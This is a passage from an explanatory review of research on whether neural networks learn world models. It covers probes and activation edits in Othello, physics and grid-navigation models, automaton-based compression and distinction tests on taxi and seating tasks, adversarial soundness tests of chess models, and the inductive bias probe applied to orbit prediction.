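The network's representation of the board is also partly independent of the game's rules. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained networks on pairs of games that use the same squares but different rules. In one variant, players remove trapped discs instead of flipping them. Probes fitted to ordinary Othello could be used to edit the represented board in this variant almost as well as probes fitted to the variant itself. Part of the network's middle layers also represents which game is in progress. Changing this part could switch which game's rules the network applied to an ambiguous series of moves.

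There is less causal evidence about how networks represent the rules themselves. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) fitted linear probes that distinguished legal moves from illegal ones and also distinguished between types of illegal move (onto an occupied square, trapping nothing, or out of turn). They did not test whether pushing the activations towards "illegal" would change the network's predictions, but left this for future work.

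### Swapping one pendulum's energy for another's

A network needs information about the board to pick a legal Othello move, but it doesn't need a pendulum's energy to predict the pendulum's next position if the input already includes the angle and speed. Liao and Cao decoded energy almost perfectly from networks trained on prediction tasks like this one, and used a four-step method to test whether the networks used it.

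1. Fit a linear probe for energy and scale its weights into a direction, u, of length 1.
2. Choose a target state, s, and a donor state, s′. Replace the part of the target's activations that lies along u with the donor's: h(s) + u[u·h(s′) − u·h(s)]. Everything at right angles to u stays the same.
3. Run the remaining layers for one prediction. A longer rollout would mix the effect of the change with errors that build up from step to step.
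4. Repeat this for many pairs. Calculate the correlation, τ, between the change in a number taken from the output and the difference in energy between donor and target.

The output follows the donor's energy if τ is close to 1 and has no consistent relationship to it if τ is near 0. As controls, Liao and Cao repeated the procedure with a random direction and with a probe fitted to shuffled energies, and required τ to be about 0 for both.

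For a network trained to predict a pendulum's next state, the probe's R² was 1.00, but τ was −0.01. A small additional output stage was then trained on the same frozen activations to predict the highest angle the pendulum reaches, which depends only on its energy. With this new output, τ was 0.97. Other systems showed a similar contrast.

| System | Quantity | R² of probe | τ, next state | τ, new output |
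|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| Pendulum, transformer given past states | Energy | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Electrical circuit | Energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Particle attracted to a centre | Angular momentum | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Orbit under gravity | Energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0.39 |
| Wave | Energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Fluid flow (Poseidon-B) | Kinetic energy | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.85 |

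The best evidence that the contrast isn't peculiar to very small networks is Poseidon-B, a 158-million-parameter network that other researchers had already trained to predict fluid flows and similar systems. The wave result is less relevant than its R² of 0.99 suggests, because that figure comes from a network trained to output energy. Energy was barely decodable (R² of 0.13) from the network trained to predict the next state, so that network can't be an example of one that encodes energy without using it.

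Liao and Cao propose that the effect of replacing a quantity on a next-state prediction depends on the quantity's overall linear relationship with the network's outputs. Total momentum is a weighted sum of velocities, which are among those outputs, so a change along the momentum direction can shift the outputs whether or not the network uses momentum to make its prediction. Energy depends on squares or other nonlinear functions of the outputs. If it has no overall linear relationship with them, the rule predicts a τ of about 0.

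Momentum gave strong negative correlations. In the wave system, τ was −0.71. For two masses joined by a spring, the main reported value is −1.02, which must be a mistake because a correlation cannot be lower than −1. The correlation also depends on the layer's distance from the output. For a quantity that is a simple sum of the outputs, τ was 0.36 in a late layer of Poseidon-B but only 0.06 in the middle of the network.

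They trained an output for the spring system that gives asinh(P), a curved function of the total momentum P, and τ became +0.60. They consider this the decisive test of the rule and argue that only the algebra of the output had changed. But the task changed too, because the new output depends only on momentum, whereas a list of velocities contains much more information.

### What a τ of zero can miss

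The rule also points to a problem with τ. If a network did use energy to set the size of a pendulum's swing, swapping in a higher energy would make the predicted velocity more positive when the pendulum was moving right and more negative when it was moving left. Over many states, these changes would cancel out, and τ would be near zero. Liao and Cao describe taking the next-state measurement from one coordinate of the prediction, so their test might fail to detect this kind of use. A better test would calculate the energy of the whole predicted state and check whether it follows the donor's energy.

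Redundant copies could also hide use, because if a network stores energy along several directions, replacing one leaves the original value available in the others. Liao and Cao saw signs of this when they varied the width of a pendulum network with an energy-related output. As the width increased from 16 to 64, the probe's R² stayed at 0.98 but τ fell from 0.70 to 0.19, so they treat their τ values as lower bounds. For the network's next-state predictions, replacing up to 16 directions at once still had no more effect than replacing random ones, which makes hidden copies a less likely explanation for the lack of effect there. τ also depends on how they estimate it. For the pendulum's new output, a more conservative calculation gave 0.17 instead of 0.97.

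The contrast between the two columns of τ is also less surprising given how the last column was produced. Liao and Cao had trained a new output stage to extract energy, or something that depends on it, from the activations. A high τ in that column shows that the new stage uses the energy direction, but not that the original network would have used it for anything.

Still, these networks quite likely don't use energy to predict the next state, since the angle and speed are enough. Liao and Cao call this the worst case for finding a conserved quantity that a network uses. But none of the networks was a language model, and all except Poseidon-B had fewer than 100,000 parameters, so the results don't show that language models ignore the physical quantities in their activations.

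Liao and Cao also report a practical benefit of testing for use. They took 12 models trained on a task with a shortcut, a misleading clue that works on the training data but not elsewhere. A probe recovered the relevant quantity from every model with an R² of 1.00, but six of the models relied on the shortcut and had an accuracy of only 0.14 outside the training conditions. The other six scored 1.00. The difference between the two kinds of τ averaged −0.13 in the models that failed and 0.66 in those that succeeded, and its correlation with accuracy across all 12 was 0.97. This correlation makes the measure look more precise than the test can show, because almost any measure that separates two such distinct groups will have a correlation near 1. Testing models that rely on the shortcut to different degrees would be more informative.

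### Finding the rule for a mass on a spring

A network should be more likely to use a quantity when it can't predict well without it. Kantamneni and colleagues gave small transformers, the type of network used in language models, the positions and velocities of a mass on a spring at successive times. The spring's stiffness and the time step varied between series, so the network had to use the earlier readings to infer something equivalent to the four coefficients of the rule that updates position and velocity.

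Kantamneni and colleagues compared the matrix exponential method, which applies those four coefficients directly, with two common approximations. A Taylor expansion adds successively smaller corrections to the current state. A linear multistep method combines rates of change from several past readings. Each method needs its own intermediate coefficients, so the researchers could look for them in the activations.

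They developed four criteria on a simpler task, in which a network sees pairs of numbers related by y = wx and has to predict y for a new x. If the network works by finding w:

- a probe should be able to recover w from the activations;
- networks that encode w better should make better predictions;
- w should account for most of the variation in some set of activations;
- changing w in the activations should change the prediction to match.

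The last criterion was hard to meet even here. Attempts to set w to 0.5 inside 25 networks worked fully in four, partly in five, and not at all in 16. Some networks seemed to encode w², which is the same for 0.5 and −0.5, and their outputs after the change reflected both values.

For the spring, they again used 25 networks, with one to five layers. They fitted a probe in reverse, predicting the activations from a method's coefficients. They then intervened by replacing the real activations with the predicted ones, which contained only information from the coefficients, and checked whether the network could still predict the motion. The table summarises the results, using the best value in the first and third rows.

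| Test | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well a probe recovers the coefficients (R²) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between encoding and accuracy | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Share of variation in activations explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Networks that still beat guessing after replacement | 44% | 44% | 72% |

The matrix exponential did best on every test. When the researchers replaced activations using its coefficients, 18 of the 25 networks still beat guessing, and the errors were about a tenth as large as with the other methods. In a further test, the researchers inserted activations corresponding to the coefficients for a different time step, and the networks made predictions suited to that time step. This is close to what a causal test of a physical law should look like, because the researchers changed the rule for the motion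 and the networks' predictions changed to match.

The other two methods' scores show how probes can mislead. Their coefficients were fairly easy to decode, but Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that the networks do not use them. All three sets of coefficients depend on the same spring and time step, so probes can partly recover the other two sets from a network that holds only one. To check this, the researchers made artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone, and the other two methods scored about as well on them as on the real ones. The networks were also unlikely to use these two methods because they are approximations that are accurate only for short time steps, and some of the series had steps nearly as long as a full oscillation.

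With friction, the share of variation that the matrix exponential explained fell from 0.78 to 0.16, barely above the share that the linear multistep method explained. The networks were also simpler than ordinary transformers, and the data had no noise. Kantamneni and colleagues did not trace the multiplication through the weights, so the evidence is about which coefficients the networks hold and depend on, not about each step of the calculation.

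### A map in the prompt that goes unused

Language models have to infer many structures from the prompt, as the small transformers did with the spring. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found that a model may represent such a structure without being able to use it (*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*).

In the experiment, each point of a hidden grid, such as a four-by-four one, holds a different fruit. The prompt lists the fruits that someone would pass on a random walk, moving one point at a time. Since consecutive fruits are neighbours, a long enough list reveals the layout. The prompt then gives pairs of fruits, such as "lime" and "fig", where the second is two steps to the right of the first, and the model has to name the fruit two steps to the right of another fruit. The prompt uses examples instead of the word "right" because the same list could come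 from a rotated or reflected grid.

The models' activations reflected the layout, but the models did badly on the question. Lepori and colleagues call such representations "inert". The most advanced models they tested were somewhat more adaptable.

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, found that worked examples improved accuracy in nine models from seven families. They put up to 32 complete demonstrations before the question, each with its own random walk, pairs of fruits and correct answer. The fruits were in different places each time, so copying an earlier answer would not work. Accuracy improved even when the demonstrations used a grid of a different shape.

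Matsutani and colleagues fitted linear probes that turned each fruit's activations into a few coordinates, so that neighbouring fruits were close together. Probes fitted with and without demonstrations distinguished neighbours from other pairs about equally well, so the demonstrations did not give the models a better map. They did move the map to different directions in the activations, and a probe fitted with demonstrations could not read it correctly from activations without them. The researchers think the new directions make the map easier for later processing to use.

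To test whether the models used the map, the researchers erased the differences between fruits along the probe's directions and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. They did this for 20 rounds, fitting a new probe each time, to remove redundant copies of the map that a single replacement can miss. Erasing the map lowered the probability of a correct answer more than erasing the same number of random directions. The difference was larger when the prompt included demonstrations, so the models relied more on the map after seeing how to use one.

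Matsutani and colleagues say this use is only partial, and that some of the improvement comes from shortcuts such as ruling out unlikely fruits. Their comparison with random directions also doesn't show how much damage erasing other task-relevant information would do. The map is static, and they did not test whether demonstrations would also help a model use a rule for how a system changes over time, such as the one Kantamneni and colleagues found in networks trained on springs.

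## Can tests of behaviour show whether a model has learned the rules of its world?

Testing a model's behaviour requires only its answers, whereas interventions require access to its activations. Researchers choose a world whose rules they know exactly and check whether the model's predictions obey them. Choosing which predictions to check is difficult, because a model's predictions can obey the rules nearly all the time even if it keeps track of almost nothing about the state of that world.

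### A lift with five floors

The simplest worlds to test are those that a deterministic finite automaton can describe. Such an automaton has five parts:

- a finite set of states, Q;
- a finite set of symbols, Σ, such as the moves in a game;
- a transition function, δ, which gives the next state for every state and symbol;
- a start state, q₀;
- a set of accepting states, F.

The automaton starts in q₀, reads a sequence one symbol at a time, and changes state according to δ. It accepts the sequence if it finishes in an accepting state. For a game, every position is an accepting state, and there is one additional, non-accepting state called "reject". Every illegal move leads to "reject", and no move leaves it. The automaton therefore accepts exactly the legal sequences.

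Suppose a lift in a building with five floors starts on floor 1 and has two moves, up and down. Its states are the five floors and "reject". Going up from floor 3 leads to floor 4, so δ(3, up) = 4, but going up from floor 5 is illegal, so δ(5, up) = reject. The histories "up, up" and "up, up, up, down" both leave the lift on floor 3, so any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other.

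In the 1950s, the mathematicians John Myhill and Anil Nerode used this fact to define states by behaviour alone. Two histories are equivalent if the same continuations are legal after both. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a finite automaton can describe a set of legal sequences only if the histories fall into a finite number of groups, each made up of equivalent histories. The smallest such automaton has one state for each group. A state is therefore the information about the past that still matters for the future, as it was for the mass on a spring.

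Suppose a researcher tests a model of the lift by looking only at its next move. Both moves are legal on floors 2, 3 and 4, so this test can't show whether the model tells these floors apart. A test of two moves can, because "down, down" is legal from floor 3 but not from floor 2, and "up, up" is legal from floor 3 but not from floor 4. Taller buildings need longer tests. In a building with 100 floors, it takes at least 50 moves to distinguish floor 50 from floor 51.

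In the taller building, a program that chose between up and down by flipping a coin would make legal predictions about 99.5% of the time, even though it doesn't track the lift's position. On a long random journey, the lift is at the top or bottom about 1% of the time, and the coin flip gives the illegal move on half of those occasions.

### Compression and distinction

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned the Myhill–Nerode idea into two tests in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They proved that a model has recovered an automaton if it allows exactly the legal next moves after every possible history. But a model that is almost perfect on next moves may still be far from recovering the automaton, as in the coin example.

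A language model gives every token some probability, so the tests need a cut-off for which continuations count as allowed. Vafa and colleagues required the model to give each token in a continuation a probability above 1%.

The compression test uses two histories that lead to the same state. It samples 30 continuations from the model after the first history, then checks whether the model also allows them after the second. The pair fails if the model rejects any of them, and the score is the average pass rate.

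For the distinction test, the two histories lead to different states, such as floors 3 and 2. The researchers look for continuations that are legal from the first state and become illegal from the second only at the last move. "Down, down" is one, and "up, down, down, down" is another. They call the set of these the Myhill–Nerode boundary, and they find the model's own boundary in the same way, from what it allows. The test gives two scores:

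- recall is the share of the true boundary that the model allows after the first history but not after the second;
- precision is the share of the model's boundary that really is legal from the first state but not from the second.

Neither test is enough alone. The coin-flipping program treats all histories alike, so it scores 1 on compression and 0 on recall. A program that counted every move as one floor up would distinguish many histories, but it would fail the compression test because it would place "up, up" on floor 3 and "up, up, up, down" on floor 5, though both lead to the same floor.

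### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers they had trained from scratch on directions for taxi journeys. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way stretches of street, and labelled each stretch with one of eight compass directions. Each training sequence gives an origin, a destination and the directions between them. A state of the automaton consists of the current intersection and the destination, so there are about 21 million states.

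One model learned from the shortest routes between the start and end points of real rides, another from the shortest routes in simulated traffic, and a third from random walks.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest in traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
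| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three models did well on the next-turn and probing tests, and 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible. They scored much lower on compression, and the two trained on shortest routes also did badly on distinction. The random-walk model's compression score fell from 100% when the researchers looked only one turn ahead to 50% when they used full continuations.

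The scores also depend on the cut-off. When Vafa and colleagues lowered it from 1% to 0.01%, the random-walk model's compression score rose to 0.79 and its recall stayed at 0.97. At 0.0001%, compression reached 0.99 but recall fell to 0.11. The other two models did badly on distinction at every cut-off.

The researchers drew the map that each model's routes implied. They sampled routes for 6,400 random pairs of intersections and drew in the real streets wherever a route was legal. Where a route made an illegal turn, their algorithm added an invented street, chosen to make as many of the following turns as possible legal. The random-walk model's map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. For comparison, the researchers took genuine routes and changed one direction in some of them to match the model's error rate. The map from these routes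 looked much more like Manhattan.

The researchers also forced detours on the models by replacing some of their turns with other legal ones. With random detours at 1% of turns, the share of the shortest-path model's routes that were valid fell from 99% to 69%. At 10% of turns, it was 8%. The random-walk model did far better. Even when they replaced 75% of its turns with random detours, 74% of its routes were valid. When each detour was instead the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability, 51% were valid.

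### An accurate map in a model that gets lost

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models were very far from recovering the street map. This now looks wrong for the random-walk model, at least as a description of what is inside it. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined that model's activations and found an accurate map that the model uses.

They averaged the activations at each intersection and subtracted the overall average, which gave one direction per intersection. For 99.6% of intersections, they could use these directions to read the taxi's position correctly at least 90% of the time. They then "teleported" the taxi when it was one move from its destination, by subtracting the direction for its current intersection and adding the direction for another, from which a different move would reach the same destination. The model chose the new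 move in 93% of 200 trials, compared with 8% when they used random intersections and none without the edit.

The model makes illegal turns because it sometimes mistakes its position on this map. The directions that represent thousands of intersections share a small part of the activations, so they overlap. When the signal for the true intersection is weak, the signal for another can overpower it, and the model makes a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. Most of these mistakes don't produce illegal turns, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions. The illegal turns occur mainly on journeys that have already lasted a long time and are still far from the destination, which are very rare in training. Typical training journeys began 9 moves from their destination, compared with 32 in the test that produced the map.

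The compression score largely measured how hard the rest of the journey was. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of histories and could read the correct shared intersection after both histories in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. In another experiment, they kept the histories the same and moved the destination farther away, and the score fell from 0.98 for destinations up to 4 moves away to 0.17 for those more than 60 moves away. Even rare errors can also make many pairs fail. Thirty continuations of 70 moves contain 2,100 moves, so a model that wrongly rejected one move in 3,000 at random would fail about half of all pairs.

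The errors in the comparison map may also have been too mild. If one direction in a real route is wrong, the algorithm can add a mislabelled copy of the real street, and every later turn still fits. But if a model loses track of its position, its later directions may fit another part of the city, and the algorithm has to invent a street that leads there.

Strengthening the signal for the true intersection throughout each journey raised the random-walk model's compression score from 0.52 to 0.69, so a lost position explains only part of the failures. The original verdict is also better supported for the other two models, from which Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 13% and 17% of intersections using the same averages.

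Vafa and colleagues define recovery only by which sequences a model allows, and the random-walk model still falls short of that definition. But a researcher can't tell from a failed test whether the model's map is wrong or the model has misidentified its position on an accurate map. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* found a similar gap in language models trained on planning problems. The probabilities that some models gave to actions did not separate valid actions from invalid ones, although linear probes on those models' activations did.

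### Othello and seating puzzles

For Othello, the behavioural evidence agrees with the evidence from editing a network's internals. Vafa and colleagues tested two networks, one trained on random games and one on championship games. Li, Hopkins and colleagues had already changed the first network's predictions by editing its internal representation of the board. The first network scored 0.98 on compression and 1.00 on recall, while the second scored 0.00 and 0.27. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of the networks' moves with random legal ones, the first still completed 97% of games legally and the second completed 5%.

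The championship network's low score could be partly due to its imitating experts, who rarely play bad moves. Such a network will give many legal moves a probability below the cut-off, and the test then counts those moves as if the network had classed them as illegal. The detour test avoids this problem because it counts only illegal moves that the network makes.

The same researchers tested eight language models, including GPT-4, on puzzles about three people and three seats. Each statement, such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1", rules out some arrangements. The state is the set of arrangements still possible, and a new statement is legal if it leaves at least one. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but scored 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on recall. The largest Qwen 1.5 model had the best compression score, 0.53, although the paper's text puts every model at 40% or below.

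Small errors add up in this test too. A pair of histories failed if the model judged any of five new statements differently after one history than after the other. A model that misjudged 16% of statements at random would score about 0.21. GPT-4 may therefore have worked out the right set of arrangements most of the time and made ordinary mistakes in reasoning about it. All eight models are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

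### Provoking an illegal move in chess

A model recovers an automaton if it allows every legal sequence of moves and no illegal one. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tested for a weaker property called soundness. A model is sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence that leaves at least one legal move. A sound model may never choose some of the legal moves.

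There are theoretical reasons to aim for less than exact learning. No method can learn every finite automaton exactly from examples of legal sequences alone, but a learner can, in principle, eventually generate only legal ones. Exact learning can also take far more memory. For one family of automata, *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) proves that exact learning needs an exponential amount of memory, while a modest amount is enough to generate legal sequences if the learner is allowed to miss some of them.

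Soundness doesn't require a probability cut-off, and one counterexample disproves it. But a sound model may have learned very little about its world. In the lift example, a program that always reverses the last move never makes an illegal one, even if it doesn't track which floor the lift is on, because the lift only returns to the floor it just left.

To find counterexamples in chess, Balogh and Jelasity had an adversary play white against the model. The adversary plays only legal moves. Its strongest version considers each legal move a, looks at the illegal replies b, and picks the move that makes one of them most probable:

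a* = argmax over legal a of [ max over illegal b of M(b | s, a) ]

where M(b | s, a) is the probability that the model gives to reply b after history s and move a. The attack succeeds if the model makes an illegal move or wrongly declares the game over.

The researchers trained 24 models with 86 million parameters each, using six sets of games and four training methods. Three sets contained random legal games and three contained games played by strong programs or people. On new games, models trained on the largest sets chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time. The table shows how often five kinds of opponent succeeded against models trained by the usual method, predicting the next token. Each opponent played 1,000 games that began with ten moves from the training data.

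| White's choice of legal move | 500,000 random games | 2 million random games | 10 million random games | 16 million human games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an illegal reply most likely | 99.6% | 99.9% | 97% | about 39% |
| Makes a board probe most wrong | 89% | 78% | 54% | about 6% |
| Least likely according to the model | 95% | 84% | 52% | about 7% |
| Random | 95% | 85% | 67% | 11% |
| Most likely according to the model | 42% | 41% | 17% | 29% |

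None of the 24 models was sound. More training data helped, and the targeted attack was always the strongest. Choosing the model's least likely moves, as Vafa and colleagues did in their harder detours, worked about as well as choosing moves at random. A model can therefore pass a detour test and still have gaps that a better search would find.

The model trained on human games looks safest, which seems to contradict the Othello and taxi results, where models trained on random data did better. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the model predicts only a few sensible moves and so keeps games similar to those it was trained on. When they started games with random moves unfamiliar to the model, the targeted attack's success rate rose from about 39% to 67% after ten moves by each player, and to 86% after thirty.

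Some failures may have little to do with chess. In about half of the targeted attack's successes against the model trained on 10 million random games, the model wrongly declared that the game was over. Many models also failed once a game passed 150 moves, the longest in their training data. This was clearest in models that had learned to spread probability over all the legal moves, which otherwise tended to survive longer. Balogh and Jelasity took this as a sign that the models have no representation of the board that is independent of game length. But the GPT-2 design they used learns a separate code for each place in the sequence, so it has no trained codes for places it never saw. They repeated the study with 24 models of the LLaMA design, which encodes places in the sequence differently. Some of these could play legally past move 150, but they were less sound overall, and most of their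 errors came before that point.

### Do the chess models use the board that a probe finds?

Linear probes recovered the board well from many of these models, but Balogh and Jelasity found that the recovered board had little or no causal role in most of them. An attack that made the probe's board as wrong as possible was a poor way to provoke illegal moves. Training a model to report the board as well as predict moves hardly improved its soundness. When the attack succeeded against models trained on large sets of games, the illegal move was usually illegal on the probe's board too, so a mistaken board could not explain the move.

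They also compared the change in activations that would most improve the probe with the change that would most improve the next-token prediction. The two were almost at right angles in every model.

These findings apply to a probe on the last layer. No later layer could use a board found there to work out legal moves, so it could be left over from earlier processing. The successful Othello edits changed earlier layers, and the edit that teleported the taxi changed layer 11 of 48. Balogh and Jelasity did not make such edits to their chess models, so those models might still use a board in earlier layers.

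### Rules that the data only implies

Researchers can also test a model on transitions that are missing from its training data but that it could infer. Suppose the data shows that "up" takes the lift from floor 3 to floor 4, but never shows "down" from floor 4. A model that has learned from the other floors that "down" undoes "up" can predict that "down" takes the lift back to floor 3.

Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, built worlds of 1,024 states with rules of this kind. In some, one action undid another. In others, two actions had the same result in either order, or one action had the same result as two others in a row. They removed 10% of one action's transitions from the training data, choosing only transitions that could be worked out from the rule and the remaining data.

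Networks given ordinary next-state training, in which they see every state along a path, scored under 1% on the missing transitions and often behaved as if the two actions were the same. Accuracy averaged 96% when the researchers hid the intermediate states from the input, so that the network had to work out where two actions in a row would lead. Pretrained language models of 4 to 14 billion parameters showed a similar contrast after training on articles about relationships. They scored 81% on the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, compared with 0% after ordinary training.

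So a network can fit every transition it has seen without learning the law that connects them. However, these states were arbitrary labels, whereas positions in centimetres have an order and a distance between them, which gives a network more information to learn from. The inductive bias probe tests whether a model has learned such laws by measuring how it generalises from new examples. Researchers have applied the probe to planetary orbits.

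### From legal moves to physical motion

Several assumptions behind these tests fail for physical systems. The lift forbids some moves, but a mass on a spring can reach any position after a suitable push, and if nobody touches it, it has only one possible future. A tester therefore has to compare forecasts instead of lists of legal moves. To test compression, one could release the mass from rest at 1 centimetre in one run, and in another release it at 2 centimetres, stop it by hand at 1 and let go. The forecasts should match because both runs lead to the same state. Stopping the mass by hand is necessary because a frictionless spring left alone never brings two different motions to the same state. For distinction, a reading of 0.5 should lead to different forecasts depending on which way the mass is moving.

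**Continuous states.** Position and velocity can take infinitely many values, so the number of Myhill–Nerode groups is no longer finite, and two measured histories will rarely end in exactly the same state. The tester has to decide how close two states must be to count as equal, how much their forecasts may differ, and how far ahead to compare them. In a chaotic system, even a perfect model's forecasts from two nearly identical states soon diverge. Vafa and colleagues suspect that compression and distinction will carry over to richer worlds, but left this for future work. Even when the world is finite, the model's side of the comparison is inexact. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that automata sort inputs into exact states, whereas the corresponding relations in a language model are continuous and distributed.

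**Noise.** Suppose the lift ignores one button press in a hundred. "Down, down" from floor 2 is then legal one time in a hundred, when the lift ignores the first press. No sequence of presses is always legal from floor 3 and always illegal from floor 2, so the tester has to compare probabilities. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025), which deals with a different setting, notes that the automaton test assumes deterministic continuations, and instead requires a model to give the same distribution of answers to equivalent prompts.

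**Hidden variables.** Two springs may give identical readings until a hard push drives one of them into a hidden stop. Before that push, no model could tell the springs apart using the readings. It could at best track which possibilities remain and how likely each is, much as the state in the seating puzzles is a set of arrangements.

Soundness carries over more easily, because testing it requires only a way to check each answer, not a finite automaton. An adversary could search for starting conditions from which a model predicts that an isolated spring gains energy. As with the lift, passing would prove little, because a forecast in which the mass hangs motionless at 1 centimetre also conserves energy.

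A digital chip is in principle a finite automaton, because each bit of its memory is either 0 or 1. But n bits have 2ⁿ possible states, and for a single kilobyte that number has 2,467 digits. Nobody can list them all, but a tester needs only pairs of histories that are known to lead to the same state or to different ones. The adversary likewise did not need a list of every chess position, which nobody could make either.

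For hardware dynamics, such pairs are easy to construct in a toy case. Suppose a cache holds only one item. Reading A and then B leaves B in the cache, and so does reading C and then B, so whatever runs next should take the same time after either history. Reading B and then A leaves A in the cache, so a further read of B will be slower than it would be after the other two histories. The test here compares timing instead of legality, which was used in the lift example. On a real chip, temperature, clock speed and other programs also affect timing, so a tester would have to repeat each measurement and compare the distributions.

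## Does a model that predicts orbits learn Newton's laws?

In the early 17th century, the astronomer Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. This is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravitation, under which a planet and the sun attract each other with a force

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to tides and cannonballs, which Kepler's ellipses don't cover. A network that predicts orbits accurately might have learned something like either description, or neither.

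In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict orbits and concluded that it had not learned Newtonian mechanics. Other researchers have since disputed both the reason and the conclusion.

### The inductive bias probe

Many rules fit any small set of examples, so a learning system has to favour some rules over others when it generalises, a tendency called its inductive bias. A network that has learned to track the state of a world should favour rules that depend on that state. Vafa and colleagues test for this by training a network on new tasks, whereas the compression and distinction tests examine only the predictions it already makes.

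Adding a third move, "stay", to the earlier five-floor lift gives the world that Vafa and colleagues used, which they call a lattice. Their procedure, the inductive bias probe, has five steps.

1. Toss a coin for each floor to label it 0 or 1.
2. Choose 100 histories of moves, and give each one the label of the floor where it ends.
3. Fine-tune the network on these examples, which means training it further so that it outputs the labels.
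4. Record its answers for other histories.
5. Repeat with new coin tosses and a fresh copy of the network, 100 times in all.

If the network's inductive bias is towards floors, two histories that end on floor 3 should get the same answer every time, even though the answer itself changes with the coin tosses. Histories that end on different floors should often get different answers. Two scores measure this. Write m(x) for the fine-tuned network's answer to history x, and φ(x) for the floor where x ends:

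- R-IB (respecting state) = P( m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′) )
- D-IB (distinguishing state) = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

The probabilities are taken over pairs of histories and the 100 datasets. Two different floors get the same label half the time by chance, so even a perfect learner has a raw D-IB of 0.5. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network that always gives the same answer scores 1 on R-IB and 0 on D-IB, while one that answers arbitrarily for each history scores 0 on R-IB and 1 on D-IB.

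The probe takes a different form for planets because their positions and velocities are continuous. The labels are numbers calculated from the state, and the probe measures how far apart the network's predictions for two inputs tend to be. Vafa and colleagues compare the network with an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state directly and trains on the same examples. They group pairs of inputs by how similar the oracle's predictions are, then check whether the network's predictions are equally similar. If the network generalises like the oracle, a graph of its similarity against the oracle's follows the diagonal.

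### Ten million simulated solar systems

The training data came from simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets that did not affect each other. The simulation recorded the positions of the star and planets at intervals of a week or six months. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins covering 100 astronomical units (AU; one AU is the distance from Earth to the sun) and treated each bin as a token. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position from 10 million of these sequences, or 20 billion tokens.

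The model predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. When it predicted one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than if it had assumed that the planet does not move. At 100 steps ahead, the error was about 1,000 times smaller.

The model did poorly on the inductive bias probe. Six numbers describe the state of a planet and its star: two masses, and two coordinates each for relative position and velocity. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to predict weighted sums of these numbers. The networks often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

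They then tried a more familiar quantity, the force on a planet. They fine-tuned the network on the orbits of the eight planets in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly. In a larger test, they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They took five samples of its predictions and ran symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on each one.

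| Sample | Formula found for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂/r² |
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

The same search recovered the true law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample.

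The table is good evidence that the predictions don't follow Newton's law, but weak evidence that the network has learned several other laws. All five samples came from one fine-tuned network's predictions. In the simulations, planets had at most a thousandth of the sun's mass. If the formulas use the same units as the simulations, the second is constant to within a few millionths, and the third and fourth oscillate with tiny changes in the planet's mass. A search might well return formulas like these when the predictions are too inaccurate for any short formula to fit.

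A planet's mass barely affects its path, so the network could not infer the mass from positions alone, and it could not calculate the force without the mass. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by supplying two true forces from each test system, which is enough to determine the unknown factor. They also trained a second network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses do affect the motion. It did no better, and the search found a force proportional to m₁/eʳ.

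### States with the same legal moves

Scores were high when the lattice had two or three positions and fell as the number of positions grew. The table compares five kinds of network trained on next-token prediction. All except the transformer process a sequence by updating a running summary after each token.

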